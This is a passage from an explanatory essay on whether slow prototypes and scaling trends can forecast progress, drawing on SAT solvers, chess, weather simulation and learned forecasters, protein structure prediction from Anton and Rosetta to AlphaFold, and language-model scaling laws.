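The new solvers averaged 94 problems on the old computer, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. Each group solved 124 problems when counting every problem that at least one of its three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

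However, there is no fixed way to divide the credit between hardware and software. The old solvers averaged 53 problems on the old computer. Changing only the computer added 27, changing only the software added 41, and changing both added 138. The new computer therefore added 27 problems for the old solvers and 97 for the new ones.

The old solvers also differed greatly in how much they gained. On the new computer, siege solved 93 problems instead of 37, but Grasp, which had been the best of the three on the old computer, solved only three more. Another old solver, satz, went from 7 to 9. A forecaster who chose the best available program and waited twenty years for better hardware would have gained almost nothing. The forecaster might have learned this in advance by running Grasp for ten times as long on the old computer.

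In one case, new hardware did let an older method solve more problems than its successor had on the old computer. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote his own versions of several generations of solver. His version of the standard method of the early 1990s, with a step to simplify the problems first, solved 4 problems on the old computer and 45 on the new one. His version of the method's successor solved 31 on the old computer.

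Fichte and colleagues limited every solver to one processor core and 512 megabytes of memory, so the experiment leaves out what newer computers gain from more cores. They also avoided the biggest modern problems, because the old computer could not have handled them.

### Fitting a line through the historical record

In many fields, nobody has kept old programs working. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson, Ge and Manso instead collected records of performance and computing power from five fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

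| Field | Change with ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points higher | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points higher | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | Error 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points higher, out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil drilling by BP | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

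The protein figure is the weakest because Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and could work out the compute for only five systems. Two of those were versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which uses neural networks. They calculated the oil figures after removing a downward trend that occurs because the easiest wells are drilled first.

The percentages measure how closely the points follow the line. They can't show what caused the improvement, because methods were getting better while computers were getting faster. In the weather data, the calendar year accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power, so the regression can barely separate the effect of faster computers from that of anything else that improved steadily over those decades, such as satellite observations. Sudden improvements in methods are also hard to separate from the effect of compute. AlphaGo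 gained more than 1,400 Elo points from neural networks, as much as the Go line would predict from nearly 500,000 times the compute.

Thompson and colleagues nevertheless say that computing power caused most of the gains. They argue that people in these fields have tested this. For example, the US weather agency NOAA can let a calculation that must finish in one hour run for two, to see whether a computer twice as fast would give a better forecast. Such tests are good evidence that compute helps, and a sensible way to use a slow prototype. But the size of the effect has to be estimated from them, because the slope of the historical line includes changes in method.

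They also point out that the owners of these systems spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers, presumably because they believed compute improved results. But people also buy large computers to run new methods, as the Go programmers did after Monte Carlo tree search appeared. In chess, spending on hardware peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, while the programs kept improving.

Thompson and colleagues reported a stricter test in an appendix. They compared the change in performance from one observation to the next with the change in compute. This kept two steadily rising trends from looking related just because both were rising. The chess figure fell from 242 points to 93, and changes in compute explained only 3% of the changes in rating. The Go result held up better, at 209 points, with changes in compute explaining 24% of the changes in rating. For weather, the effect remained statistically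 significant only for forecasts three days ahead.

They consider this test demanding because programmers may need time to make full use of a new machine. That is reasonable, but it means some of the benefit depends on the programmers' work as well as the machine.

The paper's protein data include a more direct check. Rosetta@home, a project that predicts protein structures on volunteers' computers, ran its program with increasing compute. For the hardest proteins, the improvement for each tenfold increase was 3% according to the paper's text, but only 0.3 of a point out of 100 according to its table. Both figures are less than half of the 6.7 points in the regression for the same class of proteins, so most of the historical gain probably came from changing the program.

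For chess, the regression describes average gains better than it predicts the gain for any one program. It implies that eight times the compute should add about 220 points. Stockfish 3 gained 189, which is close, but Stockfish 8 gained between 62 and 813, depending on how much compute it already had.

In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues credit at least half of all improvement to "computing power (and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)". Combining the two makes sense for estimating the economic value of Moore's law, but a forecaster with one slow program needs to know how much of the improvement would have happened without the algorithm changes.

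### Programs written for bigger machines

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that could separate them by matching an old and a new program twice:

1. Run the old program on its own hardware, and find how little compute the new program needs to beat it.
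2. Run the new program on its own hardware, and find how much compute the old program needs to beat it.

Suppose the new program needs 1% of the old machine's compute, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's compute. The software has then improved by a factor of 100 at the old scale and 10,000 at the new scale. The extra factor of 100 comes from adapting to larger computers.

The SAT results suggest that adapting a program to its hardware can matter a lot. MapleSat19, which had won a 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer, but on the old one it solved 21 fewer than CaDiCaL and 29 fewer than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

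The ranking of chess programs can also change when they have less compute. Larry Kaufman, a developer of Komodo, reported in the thread on grandmaster-level hardware that Komodo was stronger than Stockfish at very short search depths. In his quick tests, the two were equally strong at about 15 milliseconds a move on a fairly fast machine. Stockfish may therefore not be the best program for a 486, and a program written for a 486 might play better still.

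Running an old program unchanged on a new machine can understate what people would get from more compute. Its owners would probably adapt it somewhat to use the extra memory and processors, as Hyatt did when he made Crafty search on several processors at once. A forecaster can reasonably expect some adaptation of this kind, but not improvements as large as the one from Rebel to Stockfish.

Running a new program on an old machine has the opposite problem, because developers may have needed modern computers to create it. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of 1994. Christiano wanted the experiment to leave out knowledge, such as tables of solved endgames, that took more compute to produce than people could have afforded at the time of the old program.

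Neural networks make this problem much worse. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's proposal said that KataGo, a modern Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core even when it simulates only one continuation per move. They added that nobody could plausibly train such a network on 20-year-old hardware. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, could reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, although larger networks might not fit in an old computer's memory. So a 1990s home computer could have run a superhuman chess network, but training one would have had to wait for much larger computers.

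## Weather and protein structure as slow physical simulations

Chess and Go programmers had to work out how to judge a position, but weather forecasters and protein scientists already had equations from physics for how air and atoms move. Solving those equations fast enough should have let them predict tomorrow's weather or a protein's shape, so both fields seemed to need only faster computers. Faster computers made weather simulation practical within a few years of the first slow program. Protein simulation stayed too slow for all but the smallest proteins, and a neural network learned to predict protein shapes without simulating folding.

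### Richardson's forecast

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed predicting the weather by measuring the state of the atmosphere and using the laws of physics to calculate what it would do next. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist, tried this by hand while serving as an ambulance driver in France during the First World War. He took observations from 20 May 1910 and calculated how the air pressure would change over six hours. Richardson said the work took six weeks, according to University of Washington lecture slides, which the meteorologist Peter Lynch takes to mean about 1,000 hours spread over two years.

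Richardson published the result in 1922. He calculated that the pressure at a point in Bavaria would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of normal air pressure, but the actual pressure hardly changed. He took only one time step, which, according to American Scientist, rules out the popular explanation that his errors built up because his steps were too long.

The main problem was in Richardson's starting data. In the atmosphere, winds and pressure differences nearly balance each other. Small errors in the measured winds upset that balance, and the equations then produce large, fast pressure waves that the real air doesn't contain. *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction* describes how Lynch repeated the calculation on a computer. Richardson's method again gave a pressure rise of 145 hectopascals, but when Lynch first filtered the data to restore the balance,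 the change was less than one hectopascal.

Richardson estimated that 64,000 people would have to calculate together to keep up with the weather. Lynch thinks it would have taken a million. Either number could be used as the slowdown factor in the waiting-time formula. But although Richardson had the right equations and a complete method, the method didn't work, and a million people following it would only have reached the same impossible answer sooner.

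Lynch lists three things that were missing besides computing power. Measurements of the upper air were rare and arrived days or weeks late, because someone had to find the balloon that recorded them. Nobody understood why some methods of solving the equations became unstable, and the balance between wind and pressure was also poorly understood. Other people solved these problems over the next thirty years, while computers were being invented.

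### A one-day forecast in one day

In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first computer weather forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer belonging to the US Army. Charney had simplified the equations to leave out the fast waves that ruined Richardson's forecast. A simulation becomes unstable if its fastest wave travels much further than the gap between grid points in one step, so removing the fast waves allowed much longer steps and greatly reduced the computing needed. The team treated the atmosphere as a single layer and covered North America and the nearby oceans with a grid of 19 by 16 points, roughly 700 km apart.

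Lynch (2008) reports in *The ENIAC Forecasts* that ENIAC took about 24 hours to produce a 24-hour forecast, including the time spent punching and sorting cards. The team could just keep pace with the weather as long as the machine didn't break down. In 33 days and nights they produced four forecasts, and called one "uniformly poor". Lynch later scored reconstructions of all four. In three cases, assuming that the weather would not change gave a lower average error than the computer did. But in three cases the computer was substantially better than that assumption at predicting how steeply pressure changed from place to place, which matters more to a forecaster because it determines the wind.

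ENIAC's program was close to a full-task prototype, although its task was narrow. It predicted the large-scale flow of air a few kilometres up, but not rain. If forecasters needed the answer within an hour, the slowdown factor was 24, and with computing power doubling every year, they would have waited about four and a half years for a fast enough computer. Charney called the delay "purely a technological problem". Two years later, his team made the same forecast on a new computer in five minutes, 288 times as fast.

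Forecasters began using computer models operationally within about five years of the ENIAC experiment. The first attempts to improve the forecasts by adding layers used more compute and made them worse, so forecasters went back to the single-layer model and were using it when regular operations began in 1958. More realistic models replaced it once meteorologists had learned how to make them work.

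### What a finer grid costs

A grid with points 700 km apart can't represent a thunderstorm, or even most mountain ranges. Halving the spacing doubles the number of points from north to south and from east to west. It also requires halving the time step, because air and waves cross the smaller gap in half the time. The simulation therefore needs eight times as much computation, or sixteen times as much if the number of vertical layers also doubles.

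Thompson and colleagues report that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the best global forecasting systems, reduced its grid spacing from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. By the eightfold rule, that took about 12,700 times as much compute. They also report that a 1 km grid, with more layers and variables, would need another 2,000-fold increase. Computing power at the US weather agency NOAA has grown by 48% a year. At that rate, the increase would take 19 years.

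This takes a lot of compute, but it is far from a combinatorial explosion, and every step improved the forecast. NOAA's average error for three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Better methods and satellite data also contributed, and regressions on compute can't separate their effects from the effect of compute itself. Still, someone who saw that ENIAC could barely keep up with the weather and concluded that faster computers would make simulation useful was right, and for the right reason. Simulation remained the best way to forecast the weather for about seventy years.

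### Weather models that learn

Since 2023, neural networks have forecast the weather better than simulations on most standard measures. A typical network takes the present state of the atmosphere, predicts the state several hours later, and then repeats the process from that prediction. Its developers train it on decades of past weather instead of programming it to solve the equations of motion.

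The GraphCast and GenCast figures come from Google DeepMind's own studies, as reported in Lee's (2026) Korean review, *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*. The AIFS figures, for ECMWF's own learned model, come from ECMWF (2025) and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*.

| Learned model | Accuracy against ECMWF's simulation | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (2023) | Better on over 90% of 1,380 measures | Ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip |
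| GenCast (2024) | Better on 97.2% of 1,320 measures | 15-day forecast in eight minutes |
| AIFS (2025) | Errors 5–15% lower for most variables | About 1,000 times less energy per forecast |

Lee also reports that a learned model NOAA introduced in December 2025 uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the agency's physics model.

Part of the saving comes from using a coarser grid. AIFS has grid points 31 km apart, compared with 9 km for the simulation. By the eightfold rule, running the simulation at 31 km would take about 40 times less computation, but would also make it less accurate. The network accounts for the remaining factor of perhaps 25. ECMWF still considers its simulation indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the air with the ocean and land. AIFS predicts a tropical cyclone's path better than the simulation does, but tends to underestimate its strength. Learned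 cyclone forecasts are improving, however. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company's WeatherNext model can give an extra day of warning.

In a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, ECMWF's simulation predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast and two other learned models. This seemed to confirm the worry that a network trained on past weather will fail on weather unlike any it was trained on. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison was unfair. Developers had trained those three networks to minimize the error of a single forecast, which makes them predict the mean or median of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C and the record is 40°C, a network that predicts the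 mean gives 39°C, so it never predicts a record in this situation, however good its information is. A single run of a simulation gives one of the possible outcomes, so it sometimes predicts 42°C.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, sets of forecasts meant to cover the range of outcomes. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of record-breaking heat observations were hotter than every forecast in the simulation's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the learned model WeatherNext 2. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, likewise found that learned ensembles were better for record heat and cold, but their advantage for wind shrank for records broken by larger margins and for forecasts made further ahead.

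For models that give a single forecast, the ranking depends on the scoring method. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that simulation usually ranks higher if the score counts only cases where an extreme event happened, while learned models usually rank higher if the score penalizes false alarms more than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical adjustment to every model's forecasts before comparing them, and finds GraphCast and FuXi, another learned model, the most informative about extremes in most settings. It is therefore less clear than it first appeared that learned models fail on record-breaking weather, though the question is less settled for wind than for heat.

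Learned weather models still depend heavily on the slow simulation. Nobody measured the temperature and wind at every grid point in 1985, so meteorologists reconstruct past weather by running a simulation and repeatedly correcting it with observations. Most learned models train on such a reconstruction. They also start each forecast from an estimate of the atmosphere's state that ECMWF or another centre produced using its physics model. AlphaGo's developers similarly used slow calculations to produce training examples for a fast network. The weather examples also contain real observations, which helps explain how a network can forecast better than the simulation behind its training data.

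This dependence on simulation may not last. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype called AI-DOP that trains only on observations and needs no simulated starting state. It uses the last 30 hours of measurements from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources, and can produce a forecast within minutes of new data arriving. So far it uses only some of the available observations.

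### Two protein problems

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, or residues once they are in the chain. Most proteins fold into a particular three-dimensional shape that determines what they do. Scientists have known since the 1960s that the sequence of residues determines the shape, so it should be possible to calculate the shape from the sequence.

A complete simulation of protein folding would give both the protein's final shape and the process that produces it, including which parts come together first, how long folding takes, and what can go wrong. But biologists mostly wanted the shape, because finding it by experiment could take months or years for a single protein.

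Simulating the process means calculating the forces on every atom in the protein and the surrounding water, moving each atom slightly, and repeating. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps, which have to run one after another.

The New York company D. E. Shaw Research built a supercomputer called Anton for this work. *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen 2011) reports Anton's simulations of 12 proteins of 10 to 80 residues. Each run covered between 100 microseconds and a millisecond of the protein's motion. Eleven of the proteins folded by themselves into the right shape. The twelfth was unstable, but a variant of it folded correctly. For 8 of the 12, the simulated shape was within 2 ångströms of the experimental one (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide). The simulations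 included more than 400 foldings and unfoldings, so the researchers could see in what order the parts came together.

Anton was a full-task prototype for these 12 proteins, which were small and chosen because they fold unusually fast. It was a small-case demonstration for ordinary proteins with several hundred residues, which may take seconds or longer to fold.

David Baker's group at the University of Washington used a program called Rosetta to predict a protein's final shape. Rosetta searches for the shape with the lowest energy, which is usually the one the protein settles into, instead of following the folding process. It builds thousands of rough models, adjusts the atoms in each to lower its energy, and picks the model with the lowest energy. *Toward High-Resolution de Novo Structure Prediction for Small Proteins* (Bradley, 2005) tested Rosetta on 16 proteins of 49 to 88 residues. For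 five of them, its choice was within 1.5 ångströms of the true shape. Each prediction took about 150 days of processor time.

The failures suggested that more compute would help. In 10 of the 11 less accurate cases, the search had not come close enough to the correct shape, which Rosetta's energy formula would generally have rated best if the search had found it. Bradley therefore names the search as the main bottleneck. But a moderate-sized protein might have 10^300 possible shapes, by an early estimate that Thompson and colleagues cite. That may help explain why the Rosetta@home project gained so little from extra computing power on the hardest proteins.

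### How long hardware alone would have taken

The published figures allow only a rough estimate of how much more compute these methods would have needed for an ordinary protein. The table uses a protein of 384 residues, which, with its surrounding water, has about five times as many atoms as the largest protein in the Anton study. If it folds in one second, a simulation also has to cover 1,000 times as much time as Anton's longest runs, so the work is about 5,000 times as great. The Rosetta estimates start from a protein of 70 residues, and the two rows are based on different guesses about how the work grows with length.

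| Starting point | Assumption | Extra compute needed | Date if compute doubles yearly | Date if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anton, 2011 | Protein folds in one second | 5,000 times | 2023 | 2036 |
| Anton, 2011 | Protein folds in one minute | 300,000 times | 2029 | 2047 |
| Rosetta, 2005 | Work grows as the cube of length | 165 times | 2012 | 2020 |
| Rosetta, 2005 | Work doubles with every 10 residues | 3 billion times | 2036 | 2068 |

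The third row was too optimistic. In 2021, methods other than AlphaFold still fell far short of experimental accuracy for most proteins that had no close relative with a known shape. The Anton dates may also be too early, because they depend on each of the billions of steps getting faster. The steps must run in sequence, so extra processors help little.

Even on those dates, simulating each protein would cost as much as simulating a small one did at the start, which in Anton's case was the price of a long run on a purpose-built supercomputer. Biologists knew of billions of protein sequences, so computing would have had to keep getting cheaper for many more years before simulation could cover a useful fraction of them.

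### How AlphaFold 2 finds a shape

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape without simulating how the protein reaches it. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the method, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The program searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so residues that vary together are probably close together.
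2. A neural network repeatedly updates two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one for every pair of residues. The second table has to describe a shape that could exist. If residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
3. Another part of the network turns this information into a position for each residue. All the residues start at the same point, and the network moves them into place.
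4. The program feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.
5. It estimates how far each part of the prediction can be trusted.

The third step does not resemble real folding, because the chain starts collapsed to a point and can break apart while the network rearranges it. DeepMind did use a conventional physical model of the forces between atoms to tidy up the final shape, but this did not make the predictions more accurate by the usual measures.

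AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known protein structures, which experimenters had spent decades collecting in a public database. *Developing an AI solution to 50-year-old protein challenge* (2020) calls the compute "relatively modest" by the standards of the time. A training run took about 11 days on 128 of Google's TPU v3 cores. The cores could perform at most 7.5 × 10^21 operations in that time, a fortieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. DeepMind also used an early version to predict the shapes of about 350,000 more sequences, and trained the final version partly on the highest-confidence predictions.

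In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of residues placed near the correct position. According to DeepMind (2020), AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and the organisers informally considered 90 as good as an experimental result. AlphaFold 2's typical backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

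It was also fast. A later version takes about a minute on one graphics chip to predict the shape of a 384-residue protein, not counting the database search. Rosetta had needed about 216,000 minutes of processor time for a protein a fifth as long. A modern graphics chip does over a thousand times as many operations a second as a 2005 processor, but even allowing for that, the newer method uses far less computation.

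Weather networks were trained on a record that a simulation helped produce, but AlphaFold was trained mostly on experimental data. Running Anton or Rosetta faster would not have produced AlphaFold, which did not need their output. AlphaFold relies on comparing related sequences, and its accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about 30.

### Whether the prototypes gave a true signal

Anton's results suggested that the physics was accurate enough and that the remaining problem was speed. Someone who read about them in 2011 might have calculated the slowdown factor and predicted that computers would work out the shapes of ordinary proteins in the 2020s. This happened in 2020, but mostly for reasons that no one could have learned from the simulation. DeepMind avoided the speed problem altogether, so the slowdown factor was no help in predicting the date.

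The progress of methods that learned from data would have been a better guide. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* recounts that by 1996 a neural network called PHD could predict local features of a protein's shape, such as its spirals. *Starting at Go* describes how researchers came to doubt that physics alone would reach atomic accuracy, and by around 2010 had begun turning to statistics from related proteins. A forecaster looking only for slow prototypes would have ignored these programs, even though they were weak early versions of AlphaFold.

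The prototypes had some relevance. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, had earlier helped simulate proteins on Anton and co-wrote *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010). DeepMind also built knowledge of protein geometry into the network. A problem important enough for someone to build a special supercomputer is also likely to attract people looking for a shortcut. That is a reason to expect progress, but it doesn't help predict when, and it would have been almost as good a reason if Anton had failed.

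ENIAC was a better guide than Anton to whether more compute would be enough, partly because it was closer to the goal. Its forecasts already covered a continent and were about 24 times too slow, whereas Anton needed thousands of times more compute just to attempt an ordinary protein. Weather forecasters could also use every small improvement. A protein model with its atoms packed wrongly is of little help in designing a drug, so there was less reason to keep funding gradual progress in simulation.

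### What protein simulation is still for

AlphaFold predicts the shape that a protein would most likely have in the database of known structures, but not how the protein folds into that shape. Of the eleven proteins whose folding routes the researchers analysed in the Anton simulations, nine followed essentially one route and the other two each had two distinct routes. The simulations also gave the average time each protein took to fold. Even an accurate final shape isn't enough to determine the routes or the folding times.

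Many proteins also move between several shapes as they work, and a drug may bind to one that appears only briefly. Slow simulations of this motion have recently begun to provide training data for faster neural networks, as slow search did for AlphaGo. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft published BioEmu, a neural network trained partly on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion, about 25 times as much as in the 2011 Anton study. It can generate thousands of a protein's possible shapes in an hour on a single graphics chip and estimate how common each one is. It doesn't show how the protein moves between shapes or how long that takes, so finding that out still requires a slow simulation.

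## Language models as weak early versions

Early language models, like the early learning programs for proteins, were weak rather than slow. A language model takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 needs about 3 billion operations per token, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 needs, but its text rambled. A faster computer would not have improved its writing, and neither would repeated attempts without a verifier.

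A forecaster had to rely on the scaling curve instead. For language models, the usual measure of performance is *loss*, or prediction error. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a real text. A token given a 50% chance contributes 0.69 and one given a 1% chance contributes 4.61, so a lower loss is better. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 30 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

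### Counting phrases

The simplest language models count phrases. A 5-gram model predicts a word from the four before it by looking up how often each word followed those four in a large collection of text. If that four-word phrase never occurred there, the model falls back on the last three words, then the last two.

In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google built language models by counting phrases in up to 2 trillion tokens of text, mostly from the web. They stored counts for about 300 billion phrases. The usual way of handling unseen phrases took too much computation at that size, so they used a crude rule that drops the earliest word and multiplies the score by 0.4. With enough text, this rule worked almost as well.

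The language models helped choose between candidate translations from Arabic into English. Brants and colleagues scored the chosen translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. At first, each doubling of the training text raised the score by about half a point or more, but with general web pages each doubling raised it by only about 0.15 points.

A forecaster could have extended that curve and correctly concluded that more text would help but that counting would never get very far. Even at half a point per doubling, a gain of ten points would take 20 doublings, or a million times as much text. That is 2 × 10^18 words, about as many as everyone now alive will speak in the next 40 years.

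The reason is another combinatorial explosion. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 3 × 10^23 five-word phrases, and a collection of 2 trillion words can contain at most 2 trillion of them. Most of the others are nonsense, but people constantly write sensible new ones. A counting model also treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated symbols, so it can't use its counts for "cat" to predict phrases about dogs.

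*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a modern version that scales counting to trillions of tokens and matches phrases of any length. It correctly predicts the next token 47% of the time in human text, and combining it with a neural language model improves the neural model's predictions. It still writes badly by itself, because it sometimes picks an irrelevant word and never recovers. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates GPT-2's training text at roughly 9 billion tokens. That is less than a two-hundredth of what Brants and colleagues used, yet GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs.

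### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory of the passage so far. It represents similar words by similar numbers, so training on sentences about cats also helps it predict sentences about dogs. The most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory).

In 2016 Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google trained LSTMs on a standard collection of news text. A good 5-gram model had a perplexity of 67.6 on that text, and their best single LSTM reached 30.0. The same year Google began replacing its phrase-based translation system with one built from LSTMs. The new system made about 60% fewer errors on several major language pairs. Someone extending the 2007 curve would not have expected an improvement of that size for decades.

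By 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had found that each doubling of the training text cut the loss of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, by 4% to 6%. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that one of the numbers in its memory tracked whether a review was favourable, though nobody had trained it to judge reviews. From these results, a careful forecaster could have known that prediction would keep improving with scale and that useful skills sometimes came with it, but could not have told which skills would come next.

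Recurrent networks also read words in order, so a 1,000-word passage takes 1,000 consecutive steps, and extra processors do little to speed up training on it. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the *transformer*, which compares each token directly with all the earlier ones. During training, it can process every position in a passage at once, which suits graphics chips.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 is a transformer that OpenAI built in four sizes, from about 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. It did poorly on most of them. Its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random, and its translations from French scored 11.5 on BLEU. On a test of factual questions, the smallest version got about 1% right and the largest 4.1%.

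A forecaster who knew in advance that GPT-3 would have 175 billion parameters could have extrapolated from GPT-2's results on factual questions in two obvious ways. When GPT-2's size increased 13-fold, its score quadrupled, rising by about three percentage points. GPT-3 would score about 10% if equal multiples of size kept adding equal numbers of points, or about 55% if they kept multiplying the score by the same factor. Both methods correctly predicted an improvement, but neither estimate was close to the 29.9% that GPT-3 scored after OpenAI showed it some example questions.

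### A power law for loss

Loss turned out to be far easier to extrapolate than test scores. In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3 appeared, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many transformers of different sizes and found that loss followed a *power law*, meaning that each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied it by the same fraction. OpenAI fitted this version to the GPT-3 family:

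loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

Here *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Since 3,640^(−0.048) is 0.675, the formula gives a loss of 1.73. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or 0.895.

| Training compute compared with GPT-3 | Loss by the formula | Typical probability given to the right token |
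|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 2.42 | 9% |
| One hundredth | 2.16 | 12% |
| One tenth | 1.94 | 14% |
| Same | 1.73 | 18% |
| 10 times | 1.55 | 21% |
| 100 times | 1.39 | 25% |

The gains are reliable, but halving the loss takes nearly two million times as much compute. Each tenfold increase in compute also lowers the loss by a little less than the one before, so if compute grows at a steady rate, loss should fall more and more slowly.

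The curve can't continue forever, because nobody can predict every word that a person will write. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.69 on their text, which differed from OpenAI's. They also found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. By their formula, GPT-3's loss was 0.31 above the minimum, with only 0.06 due to its limited size and 0.25 due to its limited training text. The 2020 curve described the results of giving OpenAI's training method more compute, and a better method already existed.

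Recurrent networks follow a power law too, but a less favourable one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports training LSTMs and modern transformers with increasing compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly loose loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. At the scale of the largest models of 2017, the gap was about 77 times. A forecaster who compared the two on small models would therefore have seen that transformers were better, but would have badly underestimated how large their advantage would become at scale.

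If an LSTM had needed 77 times as much compute as GPT-3 to match its performance, training it would have taken about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, roughly as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4 two years later. By that estimate, LSTMs might have been only a few years behind. But the gap was probably wider than 77 times at GPT-3's scale, and developers would have struggled to spread LSTM training, which is sequential, over thousands of chips.

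### GPT-3

GPT-3's loss was close to the curve, which OpenAI had by then extended by a factor of about 100 in compute, but some of its skills improved less smoothly. OpenAI trained eight sizes of the model on the same amount of text. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of two-digit additions and subtractions right and under 10% on every harder kind of arithmetic. The largest model's loss was only about 12% lower by the formula, but it got 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions right.

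A forecaster with results from the seven smaller models could have predicted GPT-3's loss to within a few percent, but would have had little reason to expect GPT-3 to do three-digit arithmetic.

### Why loss does not date a skill

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 10% to almost 100%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to nearly zero, but its overall loss falls by only 0.0000023, which is too small for anyone to notice.

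Many tasks also need a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the whole task. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many skills seemed to appear suddenly because of all-or-nothing scoring, and that progress often looked gradual when partial credit was given. Partial credit helps a forecaster who knows in advance what to measure, but someone who needs the whole task done still faces a sudden jump.

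OpenAI had some success forecasting a skill with GPT-4. It predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. Most of the programming predictions were close, but OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest by how well the smaller models did on them.

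Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. Forecasters had usually predicted loss from compute and then test scores from loss, so errors in the first step carried over into the second. The Apple researchers skipped loss and used a power law to relate the negative logarithm of accuracy directly to compute. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 50% of questions correctly has a negative log accuracy of 0.69. If ten times the compute halves that to 0.35, accuracy rises to 71%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 84%. These curves fitted several popular tests well, as long as the ratio of training text to model size stayed fixed, and they extrapolated better than the two-step method.

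On other tasks, accuracy can stay flat for a long time and then jump, or even get worse, as models grow. The choice of text for measuring loss can also change which of two models seems to be improving faster. And the power law for accuracy can't be used to make predictions if every existing model scores zero on a task, which may be the case for a dangerous or valuable new skill.
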